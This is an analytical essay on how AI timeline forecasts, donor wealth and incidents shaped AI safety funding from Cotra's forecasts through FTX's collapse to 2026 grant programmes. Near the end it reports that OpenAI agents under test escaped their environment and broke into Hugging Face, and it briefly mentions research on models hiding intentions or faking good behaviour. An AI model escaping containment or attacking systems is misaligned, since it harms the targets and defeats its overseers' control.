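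Chinchilla could reasonably lengthen one person's timeline and shorten another's, depending on what each held fixed. Cotra took the size of the network from the brain, so a rule requiring more data increased the computation she expected training to need. This baffled a reader, who thought Chinchilla should shorten timelines because it had shown developers how to get more from the same computation. That reasoning works for someone who expects transformative AI at a certain level of loss, since developers using the better recipe will reach that level sooner. An analyst who assumes that each impressive result must shorten forecasts will therefore sometimes get the direction wrong.

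### Pressure from other forecasters

Cotra acknowledged influences on her forecast other than evidence. A large revision would make her earlier report look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to update too slowly. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines and had built careers around AI risk, a choice that short timelines made look wise. For two years, people had constantly told her that her forecast was too long and hardly ever that it was too short, though she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have called it too short.

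Another forecaster was more explicit about being influenced by other people's timelines. The reasons given in *Updating my AI timelines* include underestimated returns to scaling, the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training, and, after an adjustment for the bandwagon effect, the fact that "almost everyone else" was moving towards shorter timelines. Giving weight to others' views is sensible for an individual, since other people may know something, but it risks the kind of information cascade that had worried a participant in the 2019 discussion of MIRI's timelines.

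### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

The benchmark surprises in Cotra's sixth reason came from a contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three researchers whose judgement Karnofsky had relied on in 2016. In August 2021 his research group asked forecasters to predict the best AI score on each of four tests as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, were new and hard. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary school to professional level.

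Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, gave a probability distribution for each date. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's predictions with the results.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
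| Recognising images altered to fool the model (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The more dramatic miss was on MATH, where the best score in August 2021 had been 6.9% and the forecasters expected 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found that prediction startlingly high at the time. On the day the 2022 forecasts came due, Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. If Google had waited until 1 July, the contest would have recorded a much smaller miss for the same model.

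"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that, if this continued, researchers would need better algorithms as well as more scale. One of Cotra's readers pointed out that the new record came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with a huge amount of compute. That supports the scaling hypothesis, though not in its purest form, since the techniques also contributed to the result.

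The forecasters may not have been very good. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout per test was only about $80, spread over four years. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his range without that limit, but he was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that did not face the limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

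A fairer criticism is that everyone's ranges were too narrow for a new test that few people had tried to beat. A reader cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Anyone who had looked up cases like that would have been less surprised by the MATH score, though still surprised.

Four benchmarks are also a small sample. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy cited in its own later study of such forecasts, had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress. So forecasters had not always been too cautious about AI.

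Steinhardt and his group made their own forecasts the following year, spending an hour on predictions for MATH and MMLU (*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*). *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the experts did fairly well in that round, whereas he thought they had been even further off than the contest's forecasters in 2022. The original forecasts for MATH eventually proved far too low. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users to predict the best score by the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

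### How a missed forecast moves a timeline

A surprising score on a mathematics test is evidence for a shorter timeline only if such a surprise is more likely when transformative AI comes early than when it comes late.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AI is on a fast path and a 75% chance that it is on a slow one. She puts the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 40% on the fast path and 8% on the slow path, so her overall forecast is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 16%. She also thinks a score of 50% on MATH by mid-2022 has a 10% chance on the fast path and a 2% chance on the slow path. When a model reaches that score in time, her odds for the fast path rise from 1:3 to 5:3, or a 62.5% chance, and her forecast for 2036 rises to 28%.

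If she had thought the score equally unlikely on both paths, her forecast would not have moved. She might have believed, for example, that a jump on MATH would mostly show that competition problems are easier for machines than they look, as Yudkowsky had concluded about chess after Deep Blue. Her prediction would have missed by the same amount in both cases, but the change in her forecast depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which people rarely write down in advance.

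In the example, one benchmark doubles the odds of arrival by 2036. All of Cotra's reasons together tripled hers, and she ranked the benchmarks sixth of seven, so she evidently gave the contest much less weight than the invented forecaster does. The example also implies that steady progress should eventually stop changing forecasts. Someone who accepted the fast path in 2022 already expects high scores in 2023, so she has no reason to shorten her timeline again when they come.

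The contest may have given funders a reason to pay for robustness research even if their median timelines did not change. Robustness to altered images was the only test on which progress fell short of the forecast, and Steinhardt found it worrying that capabilities were advancing quickly while a safety property was advancing slowly.

### A ten-year update that didn't bind the budget

Cotra also wrote that, in theory, her new forecast meant Open Philanthropy should move money towards AI risk from causes such as biosecurity. In practice, it did not change the budget. Open Philanthropy would already have liked to spend more on AI under her previous views, but it was limited more by its capacity to find and evaluate grants than by a lack of money.

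This is some of the best evidence against a simple version of the forecast-update account. The person who had built the organisation's main timeline model moved her median ten years earlier and said that something other than timelines limited spending. A shorter forecast could still raise spending more slowly, because a funder who takes it seriously can hire more grantmakers, and spending will rise once the new staff have settled in. She did not say whether Open Philanthropy planned to do this.

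The biggest change she expected in her own behaviour was to be more forceful, and "less sheepish", about urgency when trying to recruit particular people into AI safety. A forecast can therefore enlarge the field through conversations that grants databases don't record. She had also begun to think about how much safety research people might do with fairly limited AI systems in the few months or a year before dangerous ones arrived.

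### Why people started new organisations

Several of the field's best-known projects began in the two years after GPT-3, but their founders mostly gave reasons other than the model for starting them.

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and that April announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for theoretical work on alignment. In an online Q&A, *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*, he said he had left largely to work on more conceptual problems, which he had always expected to return to, and that he didn't think OpenAI was the best place for that work. He did not cite GPT-3 or a date for advanced AI.

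ARC's purpose does depend on scaling, however. *ARC is hiring!*, from the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 recruitment round, describes the goal as alignment methods that keep working "regardless of how far we scaled up ML". ARC now says it is motivated by the expectation that modern techniques would produce severely misaligned systems if developers scaled them up far enough. GPT-3 made that kind of scaling look much more realistic. But the argument is about what would happen at a certain scale, so it would still hold if reaching that scale took a long time.

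ARC was also cheap. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, when Redwood Research had already received more than $9 million. Measuring the field's response to GPT-3 in dollars would therefore give ARC very little weight.

Redwood set out to do practical alignment research on existing models. In its first large project, it tried to train a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury, as a small-scale version of making an AI system reliably avoid a catastrophic mistake. Open Philanthropy's short writeups mention neither GPT-3 nor a timeline, but the project would have made little sense with the language models of 2017. AI progress had at least made this kind of research possible, which is closest to the direct-response account.

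The MATS programme began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in the winter of 2021 to 2022. It matches people who want to do alignment research with experienced mentors for a few months. Its organisers justified it by pointing to a shortage of trained researchers, and treated the problem as urgent without tying the programme to GPT-3 or a particular year. A course lasting months suits short timelines better than a PhD does, but it is also a cheaper way to find out who is good at the work.

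Karnofsky's "most important century" series, which he began publishing on his blog in summer 2021, is the only one of the four projects that clearly rests on a timeline. He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could arrive this century and make it the most important one in history. He kept his long-standing figure for 2036 and added estimates of about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These estimates draw more on Cotra's report and on arguments about economic growth than on what GPT-3 could do.

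## Prizes and budgets tied to forecasts, 2022 to 2023

On 23 September 2022, a month after Cotra published her shorter timeline, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its forecast. Nick Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy to run this newer funder. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) gave three probabilities and, unlike Karnofsky's 2016 posts, specified how far each would have to move to significantly alter the fund's thinking.

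### What would have changed the Future Fund's mind

| Question | Position | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

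Beckstead defined AGI as software that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that changed the world about as much as such software would. This is close to the definition of transformative AI, so his forecast is roughly comparable with Cotra's.

The thresholds were demanding. Moving from 20% to 45% multiplies the odds by 3.3, slightly more than Cotra's odds for 2036 had grown from everything she learned in two years. Reaching 75% would take a factor of 12. But her new forecast implied a chance of just over 50% by 2043, more than twice Beckstead's, so an essay that persuaded him to share it would have won $500,000. Both had influence over AI safety money and had seen the same AI results, and Beckstead knew that Cotra's timelines had shortened. Deep learning had impressed him enough that he did not rule out AGI within 5 to 10 years, but no argument for such an early date had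 moved him far.

Beckstead's 20% came mostly from a smooth curve over the whole century. He believed computers would one day do what brains do, didn't know how much computation that would take, and expected progress in hardware and algorithms to slow down eventually. He therefore made AGI about twice as likely in a year near the start of the period as in one near 2100. If the yearly probabilities add up to 60% by 2100, they start at about 1% and total just under 20% by 2043.

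The announcement said better answers would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)", but did not say which grants would grow or shrink. A footnote added that the probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of his team or the fund's donors, which led one reader to ask whether he controlled all the money.

He reserved large prizes for large changes because these would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. A commenter gave a reason, using the example of a funder that thinks early and late AI equally likely and splits its money evenly between projects suited to each. If the funder's credence in early AI rises by one percentage point, it moves 1% of its money, and each dollar moved does only slightly more good. If its credence rises by ten points, it moves ten times as much money and the gain per dollar is about ten times as large, so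 the change is worth roughly a hundred times more. This assumes logarithmic returns, but it agrees with Cook's finding that shifts of under ten points make almost no difference.

The prizes did not cover other beliefs that could have affected the fund's spending just as much. One reader thought it would be very hard to persuade the fund to lower its estimate of the danger from 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to persuade it that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as it thought. Either change would make AI grants about a tenth as cost-effective, but only the first could win a prize. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly. The choice of questions is therefore not good evidence that timelines mattered more to the fund's grants than, say, the quality of the available projects.

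He also expected entrants to doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. A separate panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, could recommend awards of $200,000 or more for essays that deserved a large prize but didn't get one.

FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the announcement. The fund's staff had resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund now seemed very unlikely to pay the prizes. The prize could have been a clean test of whether a changed forecast would change a funder's spending, but the funding was lost before the test could take place.

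### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy launched a "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's contest, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. It accepted work first published on or after the day the Future Fund announced its contest, so that people who had started writing for the first contest could enter the second. Entrants had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

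This contest was less closely tied to funding. It set no thresholds and did not say how a changed forecast would affect grants. Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to whether it clarified the concepts, so an essay could win without changing anyone's estimate.

The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees, some from its global health side. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe. The first range matches the Future Fund's thresholds for a $500,000 prize. The panellists therefore differed by enough to alter Beckstead's thinking about grants, so it would matter a good deal which of them, if any, had a say in Open Philanthropy's AI budget.

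The philosopher David Thorstad argued for outside judges and warned that a contest judged by insiders would probably confirm what they already believed. Open Philanthropy replied that it wanted to update its own thinking and that outsiders would find it harder to represent its views.

The contest received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), published that September, lists two first prizes of $50,000. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that investors did not seem to expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that people who expect either enormous wealth or extinction have less reason to save, which should push up real interest rates, but rates were not high. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap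 ahead of its good behaviour.

David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff each won a second prize of $37,500. Wheaton argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to fake good behaviour by default, and Freitas-Groff used comparable events to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates each won a third prize of $25,000. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably doesn't pose an existential threat, and Bates worked out how uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe affects the overall risk.

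Readers disputed several of these choices. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI, even without looking at interest rates. Matthew Barnett agreed about the markets but doubted the method, since news of transformative AI might make people more eager to invest, which would lower rates. Others objected that Bates's headline figure depended on how he averaged people's answers, and that a simple average of the probabilities gave 9.7%.

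### Did the money reward only reassuring arguments?

Yudkowsky complained in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had "predictably" given all the money to critiques arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. The winners' list mostly supports him. No winner argued for shorter timelines or greater danger, and Schukraft acknowledged that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, and called its results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The tournament's superforecasters expected slower progress and less danger than Open Philanthropy's staff did.

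The complaint is weaker on timelines, because only the essay on interest rates was mainly about them, and it received $50,000 of the $225,000. Ted Sanders pointed this out with some disappointment. His own essay is listed among the entries for the *Future Fund worldview prize* as "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". A panel that mainly wanted reasons to expect AI later could have chosen it.

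Schukraft explained that sceptical winners were no surprise because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their worldview. That explains why the winners disagreed with the judges, but not why they all disagreed in the same direction. Someone who puts AGI by 2043 at 20% should find a good argument for 80% at least as challenging as one for 5%. Marius Hobbhahn's rerun of Cotra's model, which gave shorter timelines, was available to the judges and won nothing. But without knowing how many of the 135 entries argued each way, or how well, it is hard to tell whether the panel was biased or the entries themselves favoured one side.

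The judges also said they had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft said the entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". So although the prize money favoured sceptics, there is no sign that the contest lengthened the funder's timelines or redirected its grants.

### What disappeared with FTX

Counts of the Future Fund's AI safety grants vary. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives one estimate of about $20 million for February to June 2022 and a second, from the fund's grants database, of about $32 million. The New York Times, cited in *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, counted more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of that was for Anthropic, in which FTX had bought a stake. The remaining $30 million or so is close to the second estimate.

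Recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August 2022, because they fell within the three months before FTX's bankruptcy. According to *FTX examiner report*, the estate collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. That total covers every cause, and no public count seems to separate out AI safety grants. The estate's lawyers thought pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it brought in, but many recipients of less than $50,000 still got letters demanding repayment. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that in October 2023 the estate was still seeking information about $6.5 million given to the Center for AI Safety.

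Most of the loss was money that the fund had not yet granted. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that expected annual funding fell by several hundred million dollars, again across all causes. The post also reports that in September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was $450,000 a month short for the next six months, though partly because its relationship with Open Philanthropy had changed.

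### A higher standard for grants

As the FTX crisis broke in November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" commitments, its term for grants on AI, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. It said it needed a higher standard for these grants because FTX's grantees would now be applying to it, its own capital had fallen along with Meta's share price and the wider market, and the community was growing. It invited those grantees to apply, but planned to hold them to the same standard as other applicants.

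In January, Karnofsky (2023) explained the new standard in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders, sorted them into tiers, and looked for a cut-off that would keep spending sustainable. By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants were in tiers it would still fund outright. Another 30% were in a tier it would fund only under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would still have qualified.

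Open Philanthropy based the budget behind the cut-off on the available capital and a plan to spend it over 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the starting capital each year exhausts it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% exhausts it in about 50. Open Philanthropy chose a level that could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace, which implies about 4%. At that rate, $1 billion would grow to about $1.26 billion by 2040, Cotra's new median year for transformative AI. This doesn't prove that anyone ignored short timelines, since Karnofsky expected spending to rise and 4% is at the bottom of the recommended range from Cook's revised model. But Karnofsky named no AI forecast among the budget's inputs.

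He accepted that the "last dollar" calculation Cotra had been working on, in which a forecast could have mattered, was better in theory. But he had tried it and seen others try it, and the answers had never been convincing enough to override more informal judgement.

### Money against forecasts

FTX's collapse is a useful test because it removed money for reasons unrelated to AI, while Cotra and others were expecting AI sooner. If forecasts had been the main influence on Open Philanthropy's standard, the standard should have fallen, since a funder with less time should accept grants it would once have refused. Open Philanthropy raised it instead, and two of the three reasons given were about donors' money. This is good evidence for the donor-wealth account.

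The third reason, a growing community, could have raised the standard even if no donor had lost money. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to give and receives $100 million of good proposals. If another funder's collapse brings in another $50 million of good proposals, the foundation must turn down a third of the total. It would have to do the same if the extra proposals came from successful recruiting. Karnofsky did not say how much of the higher standard came from each cause.

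The field lost one funder's money, but its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, did not plan to give less, even as it became more selective. Karnofsky expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years, because many more good projects now had no other funder. Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes nearly doubled in two years, to over $750 million in 2023.

One bankruptcy is weak evidence about normal years, when donors' fortunes might rise or fall by 20%. Under any of the four accounts, a fund with no money would make no grants, and its former grantees would look elsewhere. According to Cotra, money was not Open Philanthropy's main constraint in August 2022, so a modest rise in Meta's share price that summer might have had almost no effect on its AI grants. After November, money was scarce enough for the same rise to affect them.

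## Funding decisions after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

FTX's collapse left Open Philanthropy with more applicants and a higher standard for grants, but forecasts still affected what its founders did. Twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would stop running the organisation for about three months, perhaps longer, to work on AI safety himself.

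### What the founders said in 2023

Karnofsky's first reason was a forecast that transformative AI might arrive soon, possibly within the decade. He didn't put the chance above 50%, but it was high enough to worry him, and he suspected he could help more directly than by making grants. He planned to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that an evaluation found too dangerous.

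His second reason, unrelated to AI, was that he had always wanted to help build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely. The founders had been discussing an Open Philanthropy without him since 2018 and had been preparing this step for over a year, so ChatGPT can't have started the plan, though it may have made him surer of it. In July 2023, Open Philanthropy made him Director of AI Strategy, and he worked only on AI in that post. He left in April 2024 to continue that work at a think tank (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). As in 2016, a forecast had changed how a senior person spent his time, and grant totals don't record such changes.

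In the comments on *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, a reader asked whether funding for AI risk would decrease under Berger, who had mostly worked on global health. The reply almost certainly came from Moskovitz, since the writer referred to decisions made by "the 4 of us" and named the other three. He expected funding to increase. He wrote that existential risk was underfunded because FTX's fund no longer existed and because he had "updated towards shorter AI timelines" over about five years. Open Philanthropy had also spent less than its full theoretical budget the year before.

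This explanation is better evidence for the role of forecasts than most grant writeups, because the main donor was describing why he changed his own giving. But he cited both a forecast and available money as reasons, and five years is too long a period to attribute the change to any single AI result.

Funding was slow to increase after ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to an outside count cited by the reference site Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy's own figure for 2024 commitments was $168 million, but the two counts probably use different rules, so the real increase may have been smaller.

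### Britain's direct response

Governments had no such plans to speed up. Ministers based Britain's £100 million AI taskforce of April 2023 on the Covid vaccine taskforce. They wanted Britain to build and use the new models as well as make them safe. In November 2023 they turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They promised to keep its annual budget at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it still needed the money.

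The government said the institute's purpose was to keep rapid and unexpected advances in AI from surprising Britain and the world. That purpose includes no date, and a government concerned mainly with avoiding surprise doesn't need to estimate a median year for AGI.

An AI milestone prompted Britain to spend public money, and it responded faster than philanthropists expanded their funding. By September 2023 its taskforce had arranged to work with the Center for AI Safety and with the evaluation team at ARC, Christiano's non-profit. Both groups had philanthropic funding before 2023, so some of the people able to use the public money were already working in the field because private donors had acted earlier.

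### The 2025 request for technical proposals

Open Philanthropy reported in October 2024 that interest in its AI work had spiked as AI progress accelerated. Its total staff had doubled to about 110 people, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the organisation's 2023 report. By mid-2026, about 70 staff worked on AI safety alone, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

Early in 2025 the technical safety team invited proposals on a much larger scale than in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* records an offer of roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if the proposals were good enough. The team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If these figures use the same accounting as Coefficient Giving's overall AI totals, technical research made up about 60% of the increase in those totals that year.

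Coefficient Giving attributed the request to AI progress. More capable models had made safety experiments easier. For example, nobody can study how a model hides its intentions until a model can hide them. The team therefore concluded that researchers now lacked money and people rather than useful lines of research. This explanation involves no forecast and would hold equally well if AGI were 30 years away, so it fits the direct-response account best.

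Timelines did influence other work that year. One of the organisation's goals for early 2025 was to be able to respond faster if AGI is close. Claire Zabel, a long-serving grantmaker, now leads a team that plans projects for that case. The technical team also adopted a quicker approval process for its request, which makes more sense if time is short.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Open Philanthropy's entire 2017 grant to OpenAI was about the same size.

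### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, openly based its 2025 change of strategy on an AI timeline. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to advise on many others. Under the new strategy, it decided to put nearly all its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It planned little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, less work on building the wider effective altruism community, and more headhunting for AI roles.

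80,000 Hours published two versions of its announcement that it would focus more on AGI, with different forecasts. On the Effective Altruism Forum, it said its main reason was that AGI by 2030 is "plausible", much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited the resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress. The version on its website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gives the date as "within the next decade". A student choosing a PhD in 2025 would finish in time for AGI in 2035 but probably not for AGI in 2030.

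The organisation cites AI progress, then a changed forecast, then a changed plan, which is the order the forecast-update account predicts. But many staff already regarded AI as the top priority, so some of them wanted this focus before the latest forecast. One staff member said they had struggled with a website that didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Shorter timelines may have settled a question the organisation was already considering.

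### Berger's change of mind and the 2026 budget

Berger, who controls a budget as Coefficient Giving's chief executive, described a similar change in his own views in a March 2026 letter. He had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he accepted that fast progress might continue but "on some level" expected it to slow, and each year it didn't. He admitted that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had.

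He cited evidence including the models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, large pieces of software written by AI systems, and measurements showing that models can complete increasingly long tasks. No earlier statement by the organisation's leadership so clearly connects named AI results to a changed expectation. He added in a footnote that investors also inflate bubbles by extrapolating from a rising trend.

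The same letter warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would put their time into starting new groups that could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028. A more urgent forecast can therefore limit spending in a given year if grantmakers respond by building capacity first.

Six months later, after committing $352 million in August alone, the organisation expected to pass $1 billion for the year. To explain the change since March, its head of AI safety grantmaking said that AI progress had shortened timelines. Good Ventures had been eager to give faster since at least March, and its shares in Anthropic had become far more valuable.

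Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises Forbes' reporting on those shares, which Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes first valued the stake at $500 million and later put it at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. That upper figure is about 20 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A 0.8% stake would be worth $500 million only if Anthropic were valued at about $63 billion, so the two estimates probably rest on different share prices or different guesses about the size of the stake.

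All of these explanations fit the dates. The forecast is the best documented because staff wrote it down, but Anthropic's value rose between the cautious letter in March and the enormous funding in August. Dated budgets would help show whether the forecast or the rise in value mattered more.

### After the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If incidents drive funding, funders would be expected to mention this one. Several funders invited proposals between late August and October: Thinking Machines Lab in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Foresight Institute in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, Coefficient Giving in *Project Tailwind*, and Astralis Foundation in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* gives the sums for Project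 Tailwind.

| Funder | Offer | Opening reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service | It had just released models that anyone can download |
| Foresight Institute | Grants, offices and computing in San Francisco and Berlin | AI may concentrate computing, talent and decisions in few hands |
| Coefficient Giving | Up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation | "The world is not ready for transformative AI" |
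| Astralis Foundation with Macroscopic Ventures | About $10 million in total | AI will be safer if more democratic countries shape it |

None of the four opens with the incident. Coefficient Giving's reason implies that transformative AI is coming before people have prepared for it, but gives no year. Astralis warns that "the window is closing" for countries other than the United States and China, also without giving a date. Thinking Machines Lab was responding to its own release.

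The timing may explain some of this. Coefficient Giving had its Tailwind page online by 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's part in the attack became public, and it probably began planning a programme of that size before that disclosure. These funders may also have learned little from the incident, because an organisation that has warned for a decade about AI agents escaping human control has less reason than a newcomer to change its forecast when it happens.

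Two days after the incident was disclosed, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and named the escaped model in his press release, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Attention grew again in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned of extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as it had in the whole year before. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Nate Soares of MIRI said that at least six members of Congress came to a meeting he had arranged with one, and they asked how much time was left.

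80,000 Hours also used the events. Its *Archive* for that autumn includes an article on what the Hugging Face attack reveals about the future, another on how AI cyberattacks could lead to extinction, and an appeal to "Spend 2027 working on AI safety". Incidents therefore appeared in arguments meant to recruit people and persuade legislators. If those arguments work, funders will later receive more and better proposals, but the effect on spending could take a year to appear.

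The Stanford Review argues that groups funded by effective altruists exploited the incident and Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown they already wanted. Its evidence is mostly shared donors, past jobs and friendships. These ties are good evidence that the groups knew one another and were ready to act, which would be unsurprising if donors had paid for advocacy in advance. They don't show that anyone exaggerated what the agents had done.

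The investigation itself is a better test of early funding. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour, and they published their findings on 26 August. Open Philanthropy had supported Redwood since 2021, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant to Redwood. METR started as the evaluation team at ARC, which had also received Open Philanthropy funding by 2022. By September 2026, METR had announced $71 million in new commitments within six months. OpenAI needed outside investigators within weeks, and it could find them because donors had funded this kind of work years earlier. This supports the case for starting early, whatever mix of forecasts and other reasons persuaded the donors.

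### Donors who own AI shares

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives 2025 totals and 2026 expectations for nine funders. Their combined total rises from about $540 million to about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly half the increase, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, for almost a quarter, and the OpenAI Foundation for a fifth. Many of the figures are guesses. Longview's $350 million, for instance, is its growth over six months multiplied by two. Some money may also be counted twice.

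Funders' AI safety budgets clearly depend on more than alarm about AI. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and was estimated to give $250 million in 2026, based on the $130 million in grants it had announced and its plan to give $1 billion across all causes. With two people working on AI safety, that would be $125 million per person, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give slightly less in 2026 than in 2025, although its donor has worried about AI for many years.

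Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, or $112 billion. Before the listing, Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* had put the same pledge at $86.8 billion. The figure rose by about $25 billion because the estimate of what the founders own changed. Giving 1% of the two sums to AI safety each year would provide about $1.9 billion, more than all nine funders in the Bulletin expected to give in 2026.

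None of this money has to go to AI safety. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, reports that AI workers gave $40 million in July to help farm animals after a popular technology podcast discussed the subject. Global health also has a strong claim to these donors' money. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Mint's *New AI millionaires want wealth advisers*, published just before the listing, found that AI founders had made only a handful of major gifts.

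The new donors also make it harder to separate the effect of updated forecasts from that of donor wealth, since the same AI release can make them both more worried and richer. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. METR refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Critics say it still has a conflict of interest if the wealth behind its grants includes Anthropic shares. Moskovitz replies that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Even without private gain, a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has a financial interest in the company its grantee evaluates.

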